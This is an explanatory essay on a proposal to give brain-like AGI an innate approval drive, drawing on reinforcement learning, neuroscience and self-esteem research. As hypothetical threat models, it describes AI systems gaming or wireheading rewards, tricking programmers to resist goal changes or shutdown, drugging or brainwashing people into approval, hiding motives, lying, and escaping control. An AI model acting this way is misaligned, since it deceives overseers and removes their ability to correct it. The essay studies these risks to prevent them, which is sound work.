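# Desire for approval and esteem as a reward signal for AGI

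## Reward functions, brain-like AGI and the difference between approval, esteem and status

An approval drive is an innate source of reward that fires when an agent believes that others think well of it or of what it is doing. Most people seem to have one. Praise feels good, contempt feels bad, and both shape what people do even when nothing else is at stake. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the motivations their designers intend, ask whether programmers could build a similar drive into an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to invent technologies and carry out complex projects. The hope is that a machine that cared what people thought of it would behave decently, for much the same reasons people often do. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has developed the idea in the most detail, starting from a hypothesis about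 the human drive, which he calls Approval Reward. He also thinks that copying the human drive directly into a powerful machine could go badly wrong. Understanding the argument requires some reinforcement learning, a rough picture of the brain, and more precise definitions of words like "approval" and "status" than people use in everyday speech.

### Reward, value and planning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does instead of showing it the right answers. The program, or agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that increases the return, which is the total future reward.

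Lecture slides from UT Austin give about the smallest example possible. An agent moves around a grid of cells towards a goal, and every step earns a reward of −1. Suppose the grid is just a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with the goal one step past C. From A the agent needs three steps, so the best return it can get from there is −3. From B it is −2, and from C it is −1. The agent does not know any of this at first. It keeps an estimate for each cell, the cell's learned value V, and starts them all at 0. After each step it overwrites the old estimate:

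new V(cell) = reward for the step + V(next cell)

On the first walk every estimate drops to −1, because each step costs 1 and the next cell's estimate still stands at 0. On the second walk A and B fall to −2. On the third A falls to −3, and now all the estimates are right. (Practical algorithms usually move the estimate only part of the way each time, but the logic is the same.)

The agent can plan if it also has a map and can imagine a move before making it. At B, it imagines going back to A, which would give a reward of −1 and leave it in a cell with a value of −3, for a total of −4. Going forward to C would give a reward of −1 and leave it in a cell with a value of −1, for a total of −2, so it goes forward. The agent uses the learned values to judge how good each cell is beyond the next step. The reward function only scores steps the agent has actually taken.

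Value and reward can therefore differ, which matters a lot for a clever agent. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a glossary of his working concepts, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their innate reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but they refuse because their learned value for the plan "take the drug" is low. Some people with an addiction go further and take naltrexone or disulfiram, medicines that in effect change their reward function to match their values. An agent trained on reward wants whatever it learned to value in training, which may not be reward itself or what its programmers rewarded.

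### The brain as a learner with a built-in reward function

Byrnes applies this vocabulary to people. On his account, the human brain runs a kind of reinforcement learning with a reward function that evolved. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. At first it produces little of use, but it gradually learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well they will turn out. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the innate rewards, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. An innate drive is one component of this reward function. The desire for a doctorate is not innate, so it has to develop as a person learns about the world and the innate drives reward or penalize what they experience.

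An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work uses squirrels to illustrate the division. The learning parts of human and squirrel brains have largely similar structure, but humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because different innate signals steer the learning.

Some anatomical evidence fits Byrnes's theory. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review recent atlases of the mouse brain and point out that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, with far more neurons, mostly repeats the same types. They interpret this variety as a sign of many specialized circuits, each handling a specific reflex or drive, and they count the pursuit of social approval among the innate human drives. This is encouraging for Byrnes but isn't independent confirmation, since they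 credit him with inspiring the framework and helping with the writing. The diversity of the hypothalamus also doesn't show that any particular circuit in it handles approval. The Asterisk essay, by a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns by algorithms similar to the brain's, with a reward function written by programmers rather than produced by evolution. Byrnes expects it to be a yet-to-be-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In the corridor agent, which is a toy version, the map is the model, the table of learned values is the critic, and whatever picks the moves is the actor. Today's large language models work differently, in his view, because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text. He is betting that the field will eventually return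 to agents that learn mainly from reward. The Asterisk essay concedes that his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for AGI. Much of the case for studying an approval drive therefore also depends on language models not being enough.

If the bet is right, programmers can write whatever reward function they like into a brain-like AGI's source code, but its beliefs and goals will form during training, inside an enormous unlabelled structure. This is why Byrnes puts so much weight on the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), which argues for more research on the subject, uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to show how much a small change can matter. If such a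 program gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, training makes it superb at Reversi. If the two signs are swapped, it becomes superb at losing, which takes a different strategy. Byrnes complains that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and devotes the rest to how to maximise it.

Byrnes also discusses other ways to shape an agent's goals, such as choosing what it encounters in training and when it stops learning. Still, the emphasis on the reward function seems right for a machine that starts with no goals and acquires them from reward.

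### How a sensible-looking reward goes wrong

In *The technical alignment problem* (revised in January 2026), Byrnes defines the problem as building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended. The definition deliberately leaves open what those motivations should be. Designers can fail by writing code that rewards the wrong thing, but even if the code rewards the right thing, the agent may still learn different values.

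Goodhart's law describes the first kind of miss. When you optimise a measure in place of what you want, you get plenty of the measure at the expense of everything else you value. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory whose bonus depended on the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. Software can fail in the same way. One program learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game. Another, in an example that Chen and Macosko use, was supposed to win a boat race but scored more by spinning in circles to collect power-ups.

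Approval is a measure in this sense. The programmer wants good conduct, and a person's approval is often a fairly reliable sign of it, but approval depends on what the person notices. Byrnes points out that "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" are equivalent, though only the first sounds wise, if the reward depends only on outward behaviour (he calls this behaviourist reward), because an undetected lie triggers no penalty. The harm from the gap between approval and good conduct depends on how hard the agent optimises for approval. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that limits on optimisation contain the risk, and that without them small errors in a capable agent's objective can lead to loss of human control.

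Byrnes agrees that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what its designers meant, but argues that it could understand their goal without adopting it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander. Aliens land, say truthfully that they created humanity, and explain that they made a mistake: people were supposed to eat their children. They offer to install the missing gene. Everyone would understand what the aliens had intended, but nobody would accept the offer. Similarly, an AGI might predict exactly what its approvers would think of a plan if they knew everything about it, without being at all motivated by that prediction.

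Wireheading is the extreme case. Byrnes treats it as a special form of gaming the reward, in which the agent manipulates the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. If an AGI stored its current reward as a number in memory, overwriting that number would be wireheading. The AGI could also raise the number without tampering with it directly, by drugging the people whose approval determines it until they adored the AGI. Neither would serve people any better, but drugging them would do far more direct harm.

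Whether an agent would go to such lengths depends on the form of its desires. A consequentialist desire is about how the future turns out. Byrnes illustrates this with a restaurant customer, adapting an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, over and over. The money is wasted if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table, but well spent if the customer simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. This second desire is about what happens along the way rather than a final state. Similarly, "the humans remain in control" differs from "the humans end up in control", because an AGI could satisfy the latter by seizing power now and handing it back in a century.

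Consequentialist desires create a danger called instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. An AGI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants a better solar cell both have reason to avoid shutdown, stop anyone from reprogramming them, gain money and influence, and make copies of themselves, even if nobody rewards these things. When the cancer-curing AGI sees its programmer open a laptop to change its goals, it predicts that tricking the programmer will lead to more cancer being cured than allowing the change.

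A desire for approval can be about future outcomes or present behavior. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow is a consequentialist desire, and it gives a person a reason to scheme if scheming would work. Taking pride in how one is behaving now does not directly give a person that reason.

### Approval, esteem, affection, prestige and dominance

"Wanting to be liked" can mean wanting several different things from other people. Approval is a favourable response to an act, such as a sound repair or a good speech. Esteem is a lasting favourable opinion of a person. Someone can approve of a swindler's single act of kindness without esteeming the swindler, or still esteem a friend who has just made a foolish decision. Affection is warmth towards someone and needs no judgement of merit, so many people love a relative whose judgement they don't trust.

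Prestige and dominance are kinds of status, or rank within a group. A person has prestige when others defer to them freely out of admiration, and dominance when others defer out of fear of what that person can do to them.

A boss who sacks people on a whim, and whom nobody at the firm admires, has dominance without prestige or affection. Everyone gives way to him in meetings, but they would stop if he lost the power to sack them. His staff may still sincerely think he was right to drop a failing product, in which case they approve of the act without esteeming him. When they laugh at his jokes and praise his judgement, they are feigning both approval and esteem.

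An approval drive would reward this boss according to what he believes others think of him. If he knows that the compliments come from fear, he gets little reward. If he takes them at face value, they please him as much as real admiration would, and nobody will correct him because they are afraid of him. Dominance differs from approval, but it can make people fake approval convincingly.

The human drive Byrnes has in mind is closer to a wish for esteem and affection than to a wish for rank. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in March 2025), he calls it the drive to feel liked or admired, especially by people one likes or admires in turn, and says it is closely related to seeking prestige and status but not exactly the same. He says he would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than to learn the same of some obscure official, even if the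 official could do more for his career. One person's introspection is weak evidence, but the example separates the ideas well. Secret admiration doesn't raise anyone's public standing, and Hanks would be less practical help than the official, so the extra happiness comes from being thought well of by the right approver, meaning anyone, real or imagined, whose good opinion the agent finds rewarding.

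Byrnes's phrase "liked or admired" still covers both affection and esteem, and the choice between them could matter for an AGI. An AGI that sought affection might learn to be charming, while one that sought esteem for its honesty would sometimes have a reason to deliver bad news.

### The central question

People who seek approval often do what their approvers would want if they knew what had been done, why, and what came of it, which is why the proposal has appeal. But the two can differ even among people, as when staff flatter their boss. Byrnes considers an AGI that ruthlessly pursues a single goal. If the goal is that people feel pleased with its answer soon, it will try to please and persuade them, whether or not the answer is correct. If the goal is that they feel pleased in the long run, he expects worse, because an agent with time to plan could take over and brainwash them into satisfaction.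 A better goal would be roughly what people would want if they knew more, but he does not know how to make a brain-like AGI ruthlessly pursue that. An approval drive would have to work differently, by producing an agent that cares about more than approval.

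## The proposal to give an AGI an approval drive

Byrnes arrived at the approval drive through an argument about people. He reasons that if humans can do things that eventually lead to a good future, then AGIs that resemble humans closely enough probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. In 2022, in the twelfth part of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he described two broad routes to a safe machine. "Controlled AGI" means manipulating what the machine is trying to do more or less directly. "Social-instinct AGI" means working out which innate drives make people sociable and sometimes kind, then giving the machine something similar. By mid-2026 he was much more pessimistic about controlled AGI.

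In 2024 he sketched a brain circuit that might produce these drives. In his essays from November 2025 to mid-2026, he asks how such a circuit would shape human life and what might happen if programmers copied part of it.

### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about the one receiving the reward.

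| | Their mind is elsewhere | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good feelings about me feel good and their bad feelings about me feel bad |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: their anger at me feels good |

Suppose Ann hears that her friend Zoe is enjoying a concert across town. Ann's pleasure at the news is Sympathy Reward. If Zoe is enjoying a song that Ann wrote for her, Zoe thinks of Ann while enjoying it, and Ann gets Approval Reward. If Ann saw Zoe as an enemy, she would be pleased to hear that Zoe was having a miserable evening. She would also be pleased if something she had just said made Zoe furious, which is why people sometimes enjoy picking fights.

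"Friend" here means a position on a gut-level dial between friend and enemy, rather than a relationship. The reward also grows with how important the other person seems, so Byrnes usually speaks of "friends and idols". Believing that one has such a person's approval is enough to trigger the reward. Someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, even when alone. All this is still a hypothesis. Byrnes knows of nobody who has found the neurons that would set the dial, and he supposes they are among the many small, unstudied groups in the hypothalamus.

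He would leave both enemy rewards out of an AGI. The programmers could fix the dial at "friend", so that nobody registered as an enemy. He thinks a machine without spite could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for their victims and ordinary reasoning about what would stop them. But in his theory, people respond to others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, and leaving out a major human emotion might break that process. The machine might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless engineers find a way round the problem.

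A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doubts that the two rows of the table can be separated. The commenter expects whatever produces friendship to produce enmity as well, and expects more capable systems to resist attempts to separate them. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells are responsible for the two rows, which would make separating them easier, but neither he nor the commenter has much evidence yet.

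### What approval does to people

Since praise from friends and idols feels good and blame feels bad, people seek credit and avoid blame. Byrnes says we call this a desire to help when it goes well, but it can also lead people to pretend not to know about problems, compete for credit, sugar-coat bad news and flatter others.

People also want others to like and admire them in general, whether or not they have just done anyone a favour. Some writers treat this desire for prestige as the main motive and everything else as a means to it. Byrnes disagrees, though he thinks the disagreement matters little in practice. If he brings Zoe good news, then according to the prestige theory he wants her to be happy so that she will admire him more later. He thinks her happiness as she hears the news from him is already the reward, and the extra admiration is a by-product.

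The approval drive also leads people to adopt norms. They want to live in a way their friends and idols would think well of, and they are choosy about whose standards they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Even self-declared rebels usually follow norms they picked up somewhere else, perhaps from a film character. The standards people adopt can be almost anything, and Byrnes's examples include honesty, ruthlessness and skill at skateboarding.

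Byrnes argues that, over time, approval shapes how people see themselves. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire walkers and find readers embarrassing, they will tend to see walking as what they truly want and reading as an addiction. Among bookish friends, they will tend to see reading as what they truly want and their restlessness as an affliction. Byrnes thinks people give themselves small doses of approval all day by imagining how they look from outside, and that this is much of what we call pride. He guesses, without measurements, that some people do this 10,000 times a day.

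### Where punishment comes from

Byrnes explains norm enforcement the same way. If my friends admire honesty, I want them to associate me with it, so I criticise liars where my friends can see.

A reader pointed out that approval could sustain the practice of punishing people but couldn't start it. Punishing a liar earns approval only if onlookers already treat punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for doing it, so nobody would start, and the group would never have an example to learn from. The reader added that sympathy for victims might explain the first punishments for harmful acts, but people also punish harmless offences such as dressing badly.

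Byrnes replied with a two-step model. The first step doesn't require a desire for approval. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must choose. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Beth moves towards "enemy" on Alice's dial, and Alice gets angry and lashes out. Everyone sees many scenes like this and learns that people who get angry at someone usually object to what that person is doing.

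In the second step, people use this pattern as a signal. Carol admires Doris, and Doris loves baggy jeans. When Carol sneers at Ella's skinny jeans, Doris infers that Carol firmly favors baggy jeans. Carol expects this, so she feels good about sneering. The reader found the model plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy dial moves. Byrnes had already said he had not worked out that mechanism in detail.

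The reply's first step depends on the enemy half of the table, which is awkward for the proposal because Byrnes would remove that half from an AGI. An AGI without it could still learn the signal by copying people, who already punish one another, but it would have had no motive to invent the practice itself.

Philosophers disagree about how much approval contributes to people learning and following norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues for a large role, in which approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment from early in human history and so started the process by which norms spread. On this view, a scowl can punish whether or not the person scowling hopes to impress anyone, which fits Byrnes's first step. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival account, in which people have psychological mechanisms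 dedicated to learning norms, obeying them and punishing offenders. If that account is right, an AGI with only an approval drive might lack much of what makes people follow rules.

### Why sympathy is not enough

Byrnes thinks that giving an AGI sympathy alone would be a disaster, though it looks simpler and nicer than an approval drive. Sympathy produces a consequentialist desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which gives a powerful agent the usual reasons to take control and remove obstacles, including people's own wishes. An AGI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

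He sees a faint version of this in people. Sympathy gives us some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful. It also gives us a reason to look away, since a friend's pain stops hurting us once we stop thinking about it. He thinks approval helps keep people from looking away, because they like to see themselves as compassionate.

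Approval should also restrain the urge to force happiness on people. People who take pride in respecting others' wishes don't want to be the sort of person who drugs a friend, even if it would make the friend happy. Byrnes says the resulting motives resemble virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than good outcomes. He doesn't claim that approval produces only such motives. It also makes people want to impress others in the future, which is as consequentialist as any motive that sympathy produces.

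In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates with himself whether this restraint would hold, arguing as both a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that an AGI with both drives would respect social norms while slowly nudging them towards accepting universal drugged bliss, because norms can change while the target of the desire for pleasure stays fixed. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of its conduct could notice that it was shifting human culture and disapprove of that too. The optimist also argues that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the others.

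The pessimist grants most of this but points out that nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes takes a position roughly between the two, calling the problem a possible failure in practice but not one that rules the idea out. That seems fair, though much still depends on a setting nobody knows how to find, and the existence of a workable range is a guess.

### The argument, premise by premise

Byrnes's case for trying an approval drive depends on four claims:

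1. Some people act well, and they aren't ruthless optimisers underneath.
2. An approval drive explains much of this.
3. Programmers could write such a drive into a reward function.
4. The drive would have similar effects in an AGI.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) disputed even the starting point, arguing that people really are ruthless power-seekers and that only a naive idea of how to gain power hides this. Byrnes answered that ruthless power-seekers wouldn't watch television. People also die for others, and try to keep a dying relative comfortable when doing so will have no lasting consequences. This seems a sufficient answer, since the claim only requires that some people sometimes behave this way.

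A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) raised a different doubt. In the essay, Byrnes revisits an older idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for AGIs that do only what their supervisors would want them to do. Making such AGIs safe may also make them less useful, a loss known as an "alignment tax". The commenter argued that if the same tax applies to humans, they don't prove that the problem can be solved. That would hurt the proposal more than the charge of hidden ruthlessness, because even if people can be decent, they may not be able to be decent and fully capable at once.

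The claim that approval explains such behavior is easier to attack. Byrnes thinks a person saving up for a car usually does so because saving already feels good. They're proud of the plan, and they tell their friends about it or imagine telling them. One reader replied that a concept able to explain this could explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that a rival theory wouldn't. Another argued that progress towards a goal can please people whatever others think. Byrnes agreed that approval is only one of dozens of innate drives, and that a hungry person may cross town for food while feeling embarrassed about it. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone now has to say in advance when the desire for approval should outweigh the other drives.

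Others think an AGI wouldn't need the drive. One reader suggested that any intelligent agent in an unpredictable world would learn to seek its community's approval, because the waiter you tip today might save your life tomorrow. Byrnes replied that wearing boots in snow is a good rule, but once he understood the reason for it, he could tell when to ignore it, and he did better than if he had always followed it. A clever agent without the drive would treat decency the same way, and drop it whenever it stopped being useful.

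The main doubts about writing the drive as code come from Byrnes, who wrote in late 2025 that nobody knows how to do it and that nobody has worked out all the details of how approval works even in humans. Reward functions in the technical literature are almost all behaviourist, whereas an approval drive would need access to the agent's beliefs about other people's feelings. Even if someone solved this problem, competitive pressure might keep companies from using the solution.

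The least certain of the four claims is that the drive would do the same job in an AGI. People acquire their social motives while growing up in a human body, at human speed, in a human culture, and none of these conditions would apply to an AGI. One reader raised the more basic problem that approval matters only to an agent that already values its approver. Humans don't act to win the approval of birds, and an AGI might regard us as we regard birds, or care only about the approval of other AGIs.

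Byrnes replied that answering the question would take a much more concrete design, in which programmers would have several settings to adjust. His theory does suggest part of an answer. The friend setting and the sense of importance would make humans matter to the agent, so it wouldn't have to decide that they matter before it could enjoy their approval. Programmers might be able to control both, but they would have to engineer that control, and nobody has done so yet.

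A reader of the December essay said they might trust a good person with a pill that conferred superintelligence, but wouldn't trust that person, or themselves, with one that also conferred immortality. If the reader is right, an AGI with extreme power couldn't be trusted even if its motives were a perfect copy of a decent person's.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't need to resemble human virtue, as long as together they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Byrnes is open to this, and wrote in 2026 that it would be quite surprising if the best plan turned out to be the one that imitates biology. He finds the human case useful mainly because it is the one he can study.

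### Whether the alignment dispute turns on approval

The December essay also addresses the wider debate over whether powerful AIs will pursue their goals ruthlessly and seek power along the way. Pessimists expect that they will. Their critics see mostly decent behaviour in people and today's language models, and suspect that the pessimists rely too much on theory. Byrnes is a pessimist, but he thinks his side should explain why humans don't behave ruthlessly. His explanation is Approval Reward, and he concludes that much of the dispute depends on whether future AIs will have something like it.

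The cancer-curing AGI has reason to resist changes to its goal, but people often welcome changes in what they want. According to Byrnes, this is because our views about our own desires come largely from which desires our friends and idols would admire if they could read our minds. Other people can't read our minds, but our own reward function can respond to what we are thinking. If the people we look up to admire those who grow and change, we'll want to change too. An AGI with an approval drive might likewise accept correction that a pure goal-seeker would resist. The effect is only partial, since an agent that wants to impress someone next year has a reason to keep that desire.

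Byrnes argues that institutions also depend on this drive. He estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself, which lets societies cope with the rest. Most judges, for example, don't take bribes, and they help to catch those who do. If AGIs lacked the drive, rules would have to hold up against everyone, including the officials enforcing them. Byrnes calls inventing such rules a pipe dream.

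Whether future AIs will have the drive depends on how people build them, and he distinguishes three cases.

- **Language models.** They imitate humans, who have the drive, so they show some of its typical behaviour. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists call the behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.
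- **Reinforcement learners, including brain-like AGI.** They will have no approval drive unless programmers put one in the reward function. Secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules wouldn't create one. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and to lie when that helps.
- **Ideal utility maximisers.** These are the agents of much alignment theory, which choose whatever best achieves a fixed goal. Byrnes thinks that under the usual assumptions the drive can't even fit into the framework in a way that would produce its human effects.

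One reader objected that companies will avoid building frightening systems because nobody will want to buy them. Byrnes replied that a clever, badly motivated AI would hide its motives until it could act on them, and that companies can make money from a system they know to be dangerous. He added that researchers build impressive things even when they aren't seeking a profit, as they did with the game-playing program MuZero.

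The claim about the wider debate is most useful for reinforcement learners, where it draws attention to a specific piece of missing code. It is less useful for language models, because both sides can already see their approval-like behaviour, and asking whether the models "really" have the drive mostly restates the argument over whether that behaviour will last. Byrnes also concedes that some disagreements, such as whether AIs will be tools or agents, have nothing to do with approval.

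### Byrnes's verdict

Byrnes has never presented the human drive as a solution. When a reader of the December essay asked whether an AGI might learn to game the drive, he wrote that he had "strong concerns" that it would not work in an AGI. He had no proof that it couldn't work, and planned to think more about it.

He had done so by mid-2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. In the essay, he imagines that a group has already built a powerful and ruthless brain-like AGI and asks him what reward function to use instead. Other groups are at most a year or two behind. Curing cancer safely would not count as success, because the next group might still release an AGI that nobody could control. Any useful plan has to help prevent that.

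Byrnes tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but change none of them. It would try to work out what to do about the arrival of superintelligence and discuss its ideas with people, whether or not they liked them. Byrnes wants it to take pride in finding and sharing the truth, and thinks such pride could grow from an innate dislike of confusion combined with Approval Reward. He would also keep some desire for the approval of real people. This would bring sycophancy, but he thinks it would also bring some respect for democratic fairness.

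He prefers this to an AGI that takes pride in being helpful, because most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing a disagreement. A machine that shared this ordinary idea of helpfulness would end up flattering people. He also narrowly prefers it to an AGI that would act on its own conclusions. Such a machine might well protect the world from a rogue superintelligence, but he expects it to escape human control, and the outcome would then depend on its values being right.

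The truth-seeker could fail in several ways. It might be right but not believed. If it were persuasive enough to be believed, it would also be persuasive enough to mislead everyone. It might care so much about the future that it escapes and takes charge, or so little that it neglects what matters. Byrnes tentatively thinks there is a middle ground, because some people seem to occupy it. He admits that the temperament he wants to copy is partly his own, and that this probably makes him more comfortable with the idea.

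He summarizes the plan as "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that every alternative he can think of seems worse. He has no list of the assumptions it depends on and no tests for them. He next plans to study why people's personalities differ, on the theory that the same innate drives are stronger in some people than in others. Before anyone copies these drives into a machine, he wants to know which strengths lead some people to improve the world's prospects and others to damage them.

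## Evidence that approval is rewarding for humans

Byrnes's argument depends on approval being innately rewarding for people. Psychologists and neuroscientists have plenty of evidence that approval is rewarding, from staged rejections, brain scans and the posting habits of Instagram users, but much less evidence that the reward is innate.

### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

In 1995 the psychologist Mark Leary, with Ellen Tambor, Sonja Terdal and Deborah Downs, proposed that self-esteem is a "sociometer", an internal gauge of how far others accept us. *The Nature and Function of Self-Esteem* (Leary and Baumeister, 2000) developed the idea into a full theory. It argues that early humans who belonged to groups were more likely to survive and have children, so people evolved a strong drive to keep up their relationships, along with a gauge that registers when a relationship is in trouble.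 Self-esteem falls when others seem to value us less. On this account, people want others to keep them around, and self-esteem tracks how well that is going rather than being something they want for its own sake.

In one of five studies by Leary and three co-authors, strangers in small groups exchanged written descriptions of themselves and named the people they would most like to work with. The experimenters then told some of them that they would join a group and others that they would work alone, attributing the assignment either to the others' preferences or to a random draw. People who thought the others had rejected them felt worse about themselves than people who thought the others had picked them. Working alone made no such difference when the explanation was a random draw.

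*An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem* describes two studies modelled on Leary's, with extra conditions. The effect of exclusion depended on who did the rejecting and who was rejected. The paper concludes that the idea of a single all-purpose gauge of acceptance is too simple. This fits Byrnes's view that people care far more about some approvers than others.

Many exclusion experiments compare rejected people with accepted ones, which leaves it unclear whether rejection lowers self-esteem or acceptance raises it. In 2009 Ginnette Blackhart, Baumeister and two colleagues pooled 192 studies of exclusion to find out. Accepted people had moderately higher self-esteem than neutral controls, while rejected people were no different from the controls. This is a problem for sociometer theory, which predicts that self-esteem should fall when someone is excluded, although people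 may have defences that reduce the drop. The result supports the narrower claim that approval is rewarding, since acceptance had a positive effect of its own.

A staged rejection also lasts an hour at most. For longer periods, the best evidence is Michelle Harris and Ulrich Orth's 2020 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies. They found that good relationships predict higher self-esteem later (48 samples, 46,231 participants) and that self-esteem predicts better relationships later (35 samples, 21,995 participants), with a standardised effect of 0.08 in each direction. If two people start with the same self-esteem, but one has relationships that are a standard deviation better, that person will on average end up 0.08 standard deviations higher in self-esteem. The effect is small, and the studies were observational, so something else could be driving both. But sociometer theory predicts the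 first effect, and the second suggests a loop in which people who feel accepted become easier to accept.

### Acceptance or status

Self-regard may track status instead of social acceptance. Nikhila Mahadevan, Aiden Gregg, Constantine Sedikides and Wendy de Waal-Andrews proposed this in 2016 as hierometer theory, a rival to sociometer theory. In their account, high self-regard makes people assertive in contests over rank when they are likely to win, and low self-regard makes them cautious when they aren't. In two large surveys, people with higher status had higher self-regard and were more assertive, as hierometer theory predicts. The same surveys gave only mixed support to sociometer theory.

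Status and inclusion are hard to separate in surveys because popular people often have status as well. In 2019, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides ran two experiments, with 104 and 259 participants, that varied status and inclusion independently. Raising either one raised self-esteem, but narcissism rose only with status. They found the same pattern in two new surveys, of 940 and 627 people, and concluded that self-esteem tracks both inclusion and status.

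Brain imaging doesn't settle the question. *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008) discusses two experiments from the same issue of *Neuron*, one on praise and one on status. Both found activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in reward.

A programmer copying the human drive would have to choose whether to reward acceptance, rank, or both. Everyone in a group can be accepted, but they can't all be at the top, so an AGI that found rank rewarding would have a reason to push others down. If human self-esteem responds to both acceptance and rank, a faithful copy of the drive would include some of this rivalry.

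### Self-esteem and surprise

According to sociometer theory, self-esteem follows acceptance, but the theory doesn't specify by how much or how fast. *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem* (Will, Rutledge and colleagues, 2017) expresses the relationship as an equation. Forty participants uploaded personal profiles and, a week later, lay in a scanner to learn whether 184 strangers, who were in fact fictitious, liked them. Participants were told that the strangers had been sorted into four groups, from the most generous raters to the harshest. A computer generated approval on 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of trials for the four groups, respectively. On each trial, a participant saw a rater's name and group, guessed whether that rater liked them, and then saw a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Every two or three trials, participants rated how good they felt about themselves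 at that moment.

The equation that best fitted the ratings was:

Self-esteem(t) = w₀ + w₁ × Σ γ^(t−j) × SPE(j) + ε, summed over trials j = 1 to t

SPE stands for social prediction error, which is the feedback minus what the participant expected. Approval counts as +1, disapproval as −1, and a trial with no feedback as 0. The baseline w₀ is how good a person generally feels during the task, and w₁ is how strongly prediction errors affect how they feel. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes old prediction errors count for less than new ones, while ε is random noise. After each trial, the participant's expectation for that group of raters moves by a fraction η of the prediction error.

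On average, w₀ was 0.73, w₁ was 0.04, γ was 0.66 and η was 0.04. A participant with these values who has already learned the odds would expect 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.7 from the most generous group and −0.7 from the harshest. In this example, the self-esteem scale runs from 0 to 1.

On the first trial, a rater from the generous group approves. The prediction error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so self-esteem rises only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.73 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.742.

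On the second trial, a rater from the harshest group approves. The prediction error is 1 − (−0.7) = 1.7. The first trial's prediction error still counts, but is discounted to 0.66 × 0.3 = 0.198, so self-esteem is 0.73 + 0.04 × (1.7 + 0.198), or about 0.806. This approval raises self-esteem several times as much as the identical approval on the first trial. Had the rater disapproved, self-esteem would have been about 0.726, barely below the baseline, because the participant already expected disapproval from this group. The participant's expectation of the harsh group rises only from −0.7 to about −0.63, because beliefs about other people change more slowly in this model than feelings about oneself.

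The model explained about a third of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. It also beat a version that ignored expectations and counted only the thumbs, though most of its explanatory power came from the thumbs. Changes in self-esteem correlated at 0.18 with the feedback and, after Will and colleagues removed that effect, at only −0.06 with what people had expected. When participants watched strangers judge someone else, their own self-esteem did not show the same changes. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* later used a similar task with 61 people from the top and bottom tenths of self-esteem. Prediction errors also changed their feelings of self-worth, especially in the low group.

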